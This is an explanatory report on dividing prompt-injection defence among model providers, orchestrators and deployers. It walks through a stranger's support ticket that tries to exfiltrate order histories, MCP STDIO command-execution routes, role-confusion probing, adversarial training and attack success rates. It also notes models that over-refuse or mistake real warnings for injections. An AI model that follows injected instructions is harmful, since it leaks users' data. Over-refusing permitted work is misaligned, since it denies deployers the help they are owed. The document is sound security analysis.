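# Which Layer Should Enforce Instruction Priority When AI Models Run Inside Third-Party Orchestrators

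## The parties, the message roles and the problem

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a mailbox or an order database, that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Often, several companies each supply part of an agent. A model provider trains the model and offers it to others, usually through an API, an interface that other programs call. A second company makes the orchestrator (often called a harness), the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and passes work between agents. A deployer, such as a retailer, uses the agent, connects it to data and sets its permissions.

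The agent receives text from all of these companies, from its users and from strangers, and some of that text contains conflicting instructions. Instruction priority is the rule that determines which instruction prevails. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" that determines which instructions the model should follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A full ranking of instructions by source is called an instruction hierarchy. Writing one is easier than deciding who should enforce it when the model, the orchestrator and the deployment belong to three organisations, each of which may assume that another is enforcing it.

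### Who controls what, and who can see what

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment it runs in. Very roughly, the provider is responsible for the model, the orchestration platform for the harness, and the deployer for the choice of tools and environment. This match is inexact because outside firms run many of the tools, and their output goes straight into the model's input.

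The provider controls the training, the set of labels that mark where text comes from, and any filters it runs around the model, but it sees only part of a deployment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that a model behind an API cannot tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer, or what that user sees. Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, similarly says that whether an action is consequential "often depends on deployment context the model cannot see". For example, emailing a batch of order histories can be a data breach at one firm and a routine nightly export to the warehouse at another.

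The orchestrator sits between the model and its tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for coding agents, describes the usual loop. The model reads the transcript so far and proposes an action by giving a tool's name and some arguments. The orchestrator runs the tool and appends the result to the transcript, and the model reads again. Because the orchestrator fetches the outside text, its software has the best information anyone will ever have about where that text came from at the moment it arrives. The orchestrator also carries out context assembly, the step of choosing, ordering and labelling the text for one model call. Its maker doesn't control the model's training or know the deployer's business, and may not even have the whole input, since OpenAI can insert system messages whose contents the developer never learns.

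The deployer has that business knowledge. It knows which addresses are legitimate, which records are sensitive and how bad a leak would be. It also issues the credentials. But on a hosted platform, the deployer may never look at the assembled input or learn how its customers' messages are labeled.

One company can hold two or three of these positions. Anthropic makes both models and Claude Code, an orchestrator for them. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider, runs the product and sometimes acts as the developer. A retailer that writes its own orchestrator is both platform and deployer. The Model Spec's term "developer" can obscure these overlaps because it means a customer of the API, which might be the orchestration platform, the retailer or a firm that is both, and the spec gives them all the same level of authority. A single company's engineers can trace a bug caused by a gap between layers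 from end to end, but when three companies run the layers, possibly nobody can see the whole path.

### One sequence, with the labels inside it

A programmer calls a model by sending it a list of messages, each with a field for its role. In OpenAI's scheme, "system" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages come from the application's builder, and "user" messages come from the end user. "Assistant" messages are the model's own earlier output, and "tool" messages contain the results of running a program. Other providers arrange the fields differently.

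The model receives that list as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that software first flattens the messages into this sequence and inserts special tokens to show where each kind of message begins. A role label is therefore made of tokens, like the text it labels, and it works only because providers train their models to respond to it.

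Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the tool label as marking outside content that the model should take into account but never obey. To test how strongly such labels register, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activations which label surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels. They then put an entire conversation about gardening, including the model's own reasoning, inside user labels. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the style of the writing outweighed the label. The probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

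The confusion that the probe measured in the model's representations was also related to behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack success rate (here the share of attempts that worked) rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to the strongest closed models. It still suggests that an attacker who cannot write the special tokens can get some of their effect by imitating the style of writing that goes with them.

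A label can also be wrong. OpenAI notes that the application, never the model, sets the role, and it defines the user role to include use as a catch-all for data. He and colleagues point out that when an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, a second model session, the orchestrator presents that part to the subagent as a user message, although no human user wrote it. The model receives the role label but not the text's provenance, meaning where the text really came from.

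### Prompt injection, and why databases are a poor guide

In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text that it should have treated as data. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, for instance as a user message that imitates a system message. It is indirect when it arrives through a web page, file, email or tool result. Indirect injection matters more for agents because the attacker needs no access to the system and the user may never see the text.

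Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. Suppose a shop's website has a search box for order numbers, and the site's code inserts whatever the visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database engine cannot interpret that value as a command, whatever it contains.

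In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, but a language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate channel for data. The role fields in an API request make it resemble a parameterised query, which may be part of the comparison's appeal, but they have become tokens by the time the model runs. David C prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, in which an unprivileged attacker tricks a privileged program into misusing its privileges. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do.

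*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by academic and industry security researchers, agrees that the single stream of tokens is the root cause of the problem. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Attackers have repeatedly broken such defences, but the conjecture remains unproven.

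The comparison also fails for a second reason, which better engineering would not remove. People very often want an agent to act on what it reads, whereas nobody wants a database to run commands typed into a search box. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise one issue in a software project. The agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both. Text it read has changed its task, and the user welcomes the change. The paper distinguishes this from an attack by where the text came from and how far the change goes. Even with a perfect data channel, somebody would still have to make that judgement.

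### A stranger's ticket

A retailer runs a support agent on a third-party orchestrator, which calls a provider's model. An employee asks the agent to work through the open tickets. One of them, from a stranger, complains about a late parcel. It also contains a line asking for other customers' order histories to be sent to an outside address. Since the agent fetches tickets through a tool, this is an indirect injection. The ticket passes through these points:

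1. It lands in the inbox. The retailer could filter incoming messages for suspicious content, although an attacker can rephrase without limit, and a support desk cannot refuse to hear from strangers.
2. The orchestrator fetches it. The platform's software could record that an outsider wrote this text, and keep the record attached to it from then on.
3. The orchestrator assembles the context. The platform decides whether the ticket goes in as a tool result or as part of a user message, where it would look like the employee's own request. It could also pass the ticket to a model session that has no tools at all.
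4. The provider receives the request. It can run a classifier over the input, and its training should lead the model to deal with the parcel and disregard the extra line.
5. If the model goes along with the line anyway, it proposes a tool call to look up other customers' orders. So far this is only text. The orchestrator can check the proposal against a rule before running anything.
6. The query reaches the database under a credential that the retailer issued. If that credential opens only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, the lookup fails.
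7. The model proposes a message to the outside address. The platform or the retailer could restrict recipients, require an employee's approval or block the connection at the network.

The theft needs both tool calls, so blocking either one stops it in this form, but restricting the database read is the better defense. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) recounts a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a database field, and a developer's coding agent read them and copied private data back into a field that the attacker could see. In *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, the programmer Simon Willison relays a demonstration against Atlassian's server for MCP (the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data), in which private data could leave through the attacker's own support ticket. A support agent has to be able to answer tickets,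 so if the retailer blocks only unknown addresses, the agent can still put the order histories in its reply. A narrow database credential prevents both leaks because it keeps the agent from reading those histories.

### Three jobs under one name

People use "enforcing priority" to mean at least three tasks: recording where text came from, ranking conflicting instructions, and refusing actions that are not permitted. A company can do one well without doing the others.

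Recording means keeping provenance attached to text as the orchestrator copies, summarises and forwards it. The record must cover who wrote the text and how long it will last. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) assigns every source of context a role and a scope, and counts it as an escalation when an attacker's content moves into a source with a higher role or a longer life. If the support agent saved the stranger's line to its permanent memory, the line would remain after the employee closed the ticket.

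The published hierarchies rank instructions by message role. In OpenAI's ordering, developer messages outrank user messages, and tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives them some. If the ticket is labeled as a tool result, the stranger's line should therefore have no authority. But suppose the orchestrator has pasted the ticket into a user message, and the retailer's instructions don't mention outside addresses. No two instructions conflict, so a model could apply the ranking correctly and still send the data.

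Permitting means deciding only whether an action may happen, regardless of what persuaded the model to propose it. Security engineers assign this decision to a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks every action and that the model cannot alter. In *Authority Is Not a String*, the harness checks each call against authority stored outside the conversation. *AIRGuard* (2026), another such design, records who granted an authority, to whom and for how long, and treats the grant as invalid if its issuer comes from a web page or a tool result.

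An agent can trust a source for some purposes and not others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to send a file to a partner's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The directory helps the agent make a choice that somebody has already authorised, whereas following the document would require a new authorisation. By the same reasoning, the agent may take an order number and a complaint from the stranger's ticket, but not a recipient for other people's data.

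Ranking depends on recording, because a model that ranks labels perfectly will still act on a false one. Permitting can avoid that dependence, but only if the check does not infer what the user wanted from the labelled transcript. He and colleagues describe commercial permission reviewers that do infer it from the transcript. A rule held outside the conversation has a different weakness, which is that somebody must write it correctly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and that such policies are hard to write for general-purpose agents, whose tasks are loosely worded and change along the way. The rule is easier to write for a retailer's support desk, because "Customers may see only their own orders" is short and the retailer is the party that knows it.

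## What each party says is its job

Model providers say they train their models to resist injected instructions, but that nobody should depend on that training alone. The makers of one widely discussed orchestrator say the model will be fooled, and that whoever runs the agent must limit the damage. Each position is reasonable by itself, but a retailer that buys from both is left with some work from each, and neither supplier has taken responsibility for tracking where text came from throughout the system.

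### Model providers

In its Model Spec, OpenAI takes responsibility for ranking instructions and leaves the labeling of untrusted text to whoever builds the application. It recommends that developers put such text in specially marked blocks, or failing that in a structured format such as JSON, because the model may otherwise have extreme difficulty distinguishing it from the developer's own instructions. In the retailer's case, the orchestration platform would do this, since it inserts the stranger's ticket. But because OpenAI addresses its advice to "developers", the platform and the retailer could each assume the advice is meant for the other.

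In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic says it trains Claude to recognise injection patterns, monitors live traffic to block attacks, and has outside testers attack its systems. It says that even together these safeguards are no guarantee, and asks customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent and where they let it run.

Anthropic (2026) explains that request in its submission to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It argues that a successful injection does little harm if the model runs in a tight sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach, but could do serious harm if the model has broad file access and a store of credentials. Anthropic concludes that the harness and the environment determine the damage, and complains that deployers often test the model's resistance to injection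 without examining either of them. It also says that no model will ever be perfectly robust.

This argument suits Anthropic as a company that sells models, because it shifts attention to layers that customers often build themselves. The argument is still right about damage, and Anthropic is not simply exempting itself, since it also sells a harness.

In its submission, Anthropic says less about how the harness should handle text before anything goes wrong. It assigns the harness logging, keeping transcripts and providing hooks (points where other code can inspect a step), so that a reviewer can understand what the agent did and why. It does not list keeping track of who wrote what, although it describes a problem that arises without this. A parent agent is likely to trust a subagent's report more than a raw web page, so an attacker whose text gets into that report gains "a promotion in perceived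 authority". Anthropic says there is no established way to verify what passes between agents, and it is too early for NIST to prescribe one.

Anthropic also uses the word "harness" in two ways. In the March 2026 submission, it means the software that manages prompts, formats tool calls and carries context between turns, which a platform's engineers build. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published a month later, it means the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, such as a rule to flag any expense above $100. The retailer could write these in an afternoon. A firm that accepts responsibility for "the harness" should therefore find out which meaning applies.

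The retailer also cannot easily check how well the provider's model resists injection. Anthropic concedes that there is no rigorous, standard way to compare agents on this. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results.

### OpenClaw's scope policy

OpenClaw is an open-source orchestrator that people run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. Its agents can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages as their owner.

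OpenClaw's *Security Policy* describes the model as "not a trusted principal", meaning that its decisions carry no authority of their own. Security comes from control of the host machine, logins, tool policy, sandboxing and approvals for commands. The maintainers therefore don't regard a successful prompt injection as a bug in itself, and they put such attacks out of scope unless they also get past a policy, login or sandbox boundary. An earlier version of the policy excluded prompt injection attacks without that exception.

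The qualification has had a practical effect. OSV's *OpenClaw* advisory, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a gap in the guard around settings reserved for the operator. A prompt-injected model with access to an owner-only tool could make lasting changes to the sandbox policy or the login settings. Although the attack starts with prompt injection, the maintainers fixed the guard, in version 2026.4.20.

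This is a sensible way to sort bug reports, since an orchestrator's maintainers cannot fix somebody else's model, but the default settings create a problem. The policy states that sandboxing is off unless the operator turns it on. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* adds that, for a single trusted operator, the agent can by default run commands on the host without asking, and describes this as intentional. On such an installation, an injected email could lead the agent to run a harmful command without bypassing any boundary, because the owner never turned one on. The maintainers could then close a report of the attack under their own rules.

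Memory raises a similar problem. The policy treats the agent's memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator's boundary. But an agent that can write files in its workspace could save a stranger's instruction to memory itself. The policy doesn't distinguish that case from an intruder editing the files by hand.

OpenClaw's trust page says of its security programme that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists direct and indirect injection among the risks it covers. The apparent conflict with the policy comes mostly from two meanings of "scope". The trust page covers what the security team will study, including the apps, the plugins and the marketplace for add-ons, while the policy covers which reports count as vulnerabilities. The project can therefore study injection as a risk without logging every successful injection as a bug.

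The trust page and the trust model also contradict each other on the default for commands. According to the trust page, the default is to deny commands that are not on an approved list and ask the user about them. The trust model describes a default with no approval prompts. Neither page has a date, so one may be out of date. To find out which default applies, an operator has to check the installation, and OpenClaw supplies an audit command for that.

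The project also tells operators both to distrust the model and to choose a strong one. Its trust model tells them to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to put the "model last", on the assumption that attackers can manipulate it. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* calls the choice of model "your first and cheapest layer". It cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which the success rate per attack ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the four models it names. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and also hid it from the user. *Prompt injection* also warns that adaptive attackers have exceeded 80% success against leading defences. I think these instructions are compatible, because a stronger model is an easy gain and the operator should still plan for its failure. They also show that an orchestrator project that distrusts the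 model still wants the provider to make it harder to manipulate.

OpenClaw accepts part of the job of recording where text comes from. It wraps outside text in markers that give its source as external, but the model still has to act on them. It also strips out strings that a self-hosted model might mistake for role labels. OpenClaw says OpenAI and Anthropic already clean incoming requests on their side.

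Commercial vendors set similar limits on their responsibility. HashiCorp makes Vault, which stores passwords and keys, and offers an MCP server that connects it to AI models. *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the underlying model and its inherent vulnerabilities from the threat model. HashiCorp is supplying a tool, not an orchestrator, and can't reasonably be responsible for every model that might call it. Still, a deployer who connects Vault to a model has to assess the combination with little help from HashiCorp, which knows Vault best.

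### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

In April 2026 the security company OX Security published its dispute with Anthropic over a flaw involving MCP that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. An attacker can exploit most forms of the flaw without tricking a model. The dispute is relevant here because of how the companies argued about responsibility.

An MCP server is a program that offers a tool to a model. With the STDIO transport, the orchestrator starts that program on its own machine, using a command it reads from a configuration, and exchanges text with it directly. If an application lets outsiders fill in that configuration, they can supply any command. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* adds that a malicious command produces an error only after it has run.

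OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. OX counted more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four routes:

- Some products, such as LangFlow, let a user enter the command on a settings screen.
- Upsonic and Flowise allowed only certain commands, but OX got round the restriction through the arguments that those commands accept.
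- DocsGPT and Letta showed no STDIO option on screen, but their servers still accepted one in an altered request.
- In Windsurf, a coding assistant, a web page under the attacker's control could lead the model to add a malicious server to the configuration, with no action by the user.

Only the Windsurf route is a prompt injection. The model's mistake became serious there because the orchestrator let the model rewrite a file that determines which programs run.

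OX asked Anthropic to change the official SDKs, the code libraries developers use to build MCP applications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* reports that Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the company as replying that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also paraphrases Anthropic as saying that developers were responsible for sanitising (cleaning) input, but the quoted reply doesn't include this.

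LangChain, which makes an adapter for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), told OX that the application's author must validate and sanitise inputs. The MCP project similarly warns on its security page that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to those who run servers with reduced privileges. Anthropic had given the protocol to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX first contacted the company, so it was somewhat debatable who owned the root cause.

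The makers of products built on MCP responded in different ways. LiteLLM released a fix. DocsGPT and Letta fixed their hosted services, but OX Security still listed the downloadable versions as affected. OX's main post lists Bisheng as patched, but its advisory lists all versions as vulnerable. Upsonic added a warning for users. OX recorded no fix for Windsurf, GPT Researcher, Agent Zero and several others, though some may have been fixed since.

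The vendors of the coding agents Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Gemini CLI rejected the report. Each agent asks the user for at least one approval before the configuration changes, and the vendors see no vulnerability if the user approves, even without knowing what the change contains. This leaves the user with a responsibility that had already passed from the protocol to the adapter and then to the application. Other vendors told OX that their product lets users run code by design, or that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other customers' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computing power.

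Anthropic is right on the narrow point that a function for starting programs has to start them, and that the mistake is to pass it a stranger's text. OX argues that if so many developers make the same mistake with one library, changing the library is easier than correcting them all. It proposed that the SDKs run only commands declared in a manifest, a fixed list prepared in advance, or only those on an allowlist. The allowlist would be a weak fix, because OX's own researchers had already got round two of them. The manifest looks better, though it might hinder owners who want to add servers freely. OX sells detection for this flaw, so it benefits if the flaw looks large, but its evidence from six live platforms is hard to dismiss.

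### How the Frontier Model Forum divides the work

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a shared responsibility and says guidance should match each actor to the layers it controls. Cloud computing companies already publish shared responsibility models, which set out what the provider secures and what the customer must. The brief is a step towards one for agents.

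It recommends that model developers anticipate how others will deploy their models, support safeguards further down the chain, and keep working on injection and memory poisoning. Its longest list is for deployers and covers sandboxing, narrow access, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs where appropriate. Users decide what to use agents for and which permissions to grant. It also suggests that outside parties such as merchants may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority.

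The brief defines "tooling and harness providers" as entities that provide tools or harnesses for others to integrate, but it gives them no task. Its introduction lists model developers, deployers and users as the parties who must make deliberate choices about an agent's design, and omits these providers. Yet a footnote defines the harness as managing everything except the model's reasoning, and the main text calls it "a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging, and enforcement".

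The omission may reflect the point of view from which the brief was written. The brief credits "developers" with the techniques it lists under harness controls, including one that alters untrusted text to make its origin obvious to the model. That wording matters little when a model developer builds its own harness, because the same company is responsible either way, but it leaves unclear which company is responsible when a third party makes the orchestrator. The brief also reports that some developers have implemented instruction hierarchies, but it doesn't say who must ensure that the labels those hierarchies rely on are correct.

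The table shows which of the jobs of recording, ranking and permitting each organisation accepts in its own documents. The deployer's column is long mainly because other parties have assigned it work.

| Task | Who relies on whom | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark outside text when it arrives | Providers rely on the application's builder; deployers rely on the platform | OpenClaw, for its own software; the Frontier Model Forum assigns it to no one |
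| Keep the origin attached through summaries, memory and subagents | Each party relies on whoever handled the text before | Nobody |
| Rank conflicting instructions | Platforms and deployers rely on the provider | Providers, without a guarantee |
| Decide what the agent may do | Providers and platforms rely on the deployer | Others assign it to deployers and users |
| Provide checks on the agent's actions | Deployers rely on the platform | OpenClaw, which treats a bypass as a bug |
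| Make sure those checks are switched on | OpenClaw relies on the operator for sandboxing | Left to the operator |
| Confirm that the layers fit together | Each party relies on the others | Nobody |

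## Training the model to rank instructions

Model providers take responsibility for training models to rank conflicting instructions, but they don't guarantee the result. A model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to prioritize a system message over a tool result, so the provider has to reward that behavior until the model learns it. Current models reject most injected instructions, but they still fail often enough to matter for a support desk that anyone can contact. Some attacks also succeed even when the model ranks every instruction correctly.

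### The rule the model learns

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with introducing the instruction hierarchy and training models to follow it. The original hierarchy ranked system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added developer messages between system and user messages.

Guo and colleagues state the rule precisely. Start with every response the model could give. Take the highest-ranked role and keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions. Then move down one role and narrow the remaining responses in the same way, unless that would leave none, in which case ignore the conflicting instructions. If B₀ is the set of all responses and Cᵢ is the set that role i would accept, then:

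- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none is

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for just the answer. No reply satisfies both, so the model follows the developer's instruction and offers a first step. If the student had asked for a hint in French, the model could have followed both instructions.

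Read literally, the formula would allow a model to follow the line in the stranger's ticket if that line conflicts with nothing ranked above it. A model therefore has to learn both which instructions come first and OpenAI's default that tool results have no authority.

### How IH-Challenge trains it

IH-Challenge is a dataset for reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and trains the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI describes three ways this training can go wrong for instruction conflicts. The model may break the higher-priority instruction because the task was too hard, which teaches it nothing about rank. If another language model does the scoring, it makes mistakes. The model being trained may also learn to score well by refusing anything suspicious.

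To avoid these problems, the researchers kept the tasks easy and scored the responses with short Python programs. Each task consists of an instruction from a higher-ranked role, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a program that checks the response. The instruction might be to include a certain word, output valid JSON or keep a PIN secret. Only the lower-ranked message is hostile, so success depends entirely on the higher-ranked instruction, and the program can be written before the attack is known. A language model drafted the tasks, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The researchers kept a task only if its program classified the samples correctly, and then reviewed it by hand. They excluded jailbreaks because no short program can grade them.

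Some tasks impose one constraint and others combine two to six. In another group, the model must extract a detail from a message, such as the latest city mentioned, and return it in a strict format.

The software writes the hostile messages during training:

1. An attacker model without safety guardrails receives the higher-ranked instruction and the goal of getting the other model, the defender, to violate it.
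2. The attacker drafts a message and submits it to a testing tool. The tool places it in the slot, runs the current defender and returns the program's verdict.
3. The attacker revises its message and tries again, until it stops or exhausts its budget of tests.
4. The final message goes into the slot. The defender answers several times, the program scores each answer, and training shifts the defender towards the answers that passed.

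The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a defender that keeps improving. The researchers also mix in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so the defender doesn't lose those skills.

To discourage over-refusal, the training includes tasks in which the request is harmless but the attacker rewrites it to look forbidden. For example, if the higher-ranked message says that a password is not confidential, a defender that refuses to reveal it fails. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A provider could therefore report better security for a less useful model. A retailer comparing models should ask for both robustness and over-refusal scores, since a support agent that treats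 every mention of an address as an attack can't help customers.

### What the training changed

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on this dataset and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks, broadly the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, which removed nearly two thirds of the failures. The gains were uneven. GPT-5-Mini already scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a simple password-guarding test, so it had little room to improve. On a harder test with the secret in a developer message, the score rose from 0.76 to 0.91. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. This is a weakness in a hierarchy meant to govern relations between companies, because the line between system and developer messages is the boundary between OpenAI and its customers.

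The prompt injection results also depend on the test. GPT-5-Mini-R improved from 0.44 to a perfect score on OpenAI's internal set, and from 0.88 to 0.91 on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark. The internal set is fixed, so a perfect score shows only that the model withstands those particular attacks.

The often-quoted fall in unsafe behaviour, from 6.6% to 0.7%, applies when the system message contains a safety policy, so it measures how well the model follows that policy when users push against it. It is still good evidence that the training generalises, because the training tasks involved things like JSON and PINs, and no short program could have graded the safety conversations.

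The training slightly lowered two scores. In comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, the win rate in chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI lists both under the heading "No capability regressions", but the paper describes them as slight regressions.

People then attacked the models on tasks from the dataset, revising their attempts as they went. Guo and colleagues recruited 127 remote workers across the United States and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be split among those who broke it. The attack success rate here is the share of tasks on which an attack worked:

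| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R | 52 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini-R with a second copy checking its output | 43 | 7.1% |

The workers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded less often, but they were paid generalists with varied backgrounds, and they still succeeded on about one task in nine. When the researchers trained an attack model specifically against a frozen GPT-5-Mini-R, its success rate started low and kept climbing, and the output check only slowed the climb. Simpler aids, such as repeating the higher-priority instruction after the lower-priority one, had helped the original GPT-5-Mini. With the trained version, they reduced capability more and improved robustness less, and some made both worse.

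Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained together. OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red learns in roughly this way, improving as the defending models do. OpenAI says that in one test of indirect injection, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders. OpenAI uses these attacks to train its current models, which therefore face a much stronger opponent than the one in IH-Challenge.

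### What the system cards count

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's safety tests, states that Astra resisted GPT-Red's indirect attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra resisted direct attacks 99.99% of the time. OpenAI averages these rates over queries to the defending model. Such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in production, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the previous generation.

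The approach used to train Astra also came from GPT-Red, so a test by someone else is more informative. The security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at 8.5% for Astra, with safeguards enabled, and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it is much less reassuring than the 99.79% figure.

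OpenAI's cheaper models do worse on the attacks that matter most to a support desk. 鲍 reports their scores in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on the hierarchy test, in which a user tries to outrank the developer, and 97.13% on indirect injection, in which the attack comes through text like the stranger's ticket. Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%, which means it fails on indirect injection about twenty times as often as Astra did in September.

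Luna's indirect failure rate of 4.20% also looks worse than the 2.94% that TechRepublic reports for GPT-5.6 Luna in August. The Astra card, by contrast, describes both smaller models as substantial improvements over their predecessors. The attacks may have changed between cards, so the two figures don't prove a regression, but they show how hard it is to follow one model line across reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) of 17 November already covers successors to Astra and Sol.

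OpenAI also tested dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. In 100 runs, each agent received 334 ordinary emails and 166 malicious ones, and none of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. GPT-Red then refined single emails over 2,638 attempts and failed every time. Even if those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.1%. Human testers found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised its confirmation policy, and says that the remaining attacks need considerable preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

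These tests cover Astra inside OpenAI's own orchestrator, with a confirmation policy written for that product. According to the OpenAI card, the dots orchestrator gives this policy a higher priority than Codex, the company's coding agent, gives its own. A retailer running Astra inside another company's software can't assume the trained model will perform as it did in these tests.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and about 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on another Gray Swan benchmark. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic says that the newer Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection. Attack success depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the card for the older Opus 4.6, a single attempt against an agent that operates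 a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (May 2025) explains how Google DeepMind tests and hardens its models against attacks that adapt to the defence. Because it predates the Gemini models a retailer would buy now, it can't show how often attacks succeed against them. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

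The table converts the main figures to failure rates.

| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Queries to the model | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Queries to the model | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect | Queries to the model | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
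| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, agent red-teaming | One attempt | about 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, agent red-teaming | Success after 100 adaptive attempts | 5–6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 4.7's 5–6% both come from Gray Swan, but from different attacks with different numbers of attempts, so ranking the vendors by these figures would be a mistake.

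Training a model to distrust what it reads may also lead it to ignore legitimate warnings. According to 鲍, OpenAI says its models sometimes mistake an obstacle for a prompt injection in tests where they should respect a warning or restriction they meet while working. A genuine "access denied" message reaches the model through the same channel as an attacker's text, so a model that has learned to disregard commands from that channel might disregard the message too.

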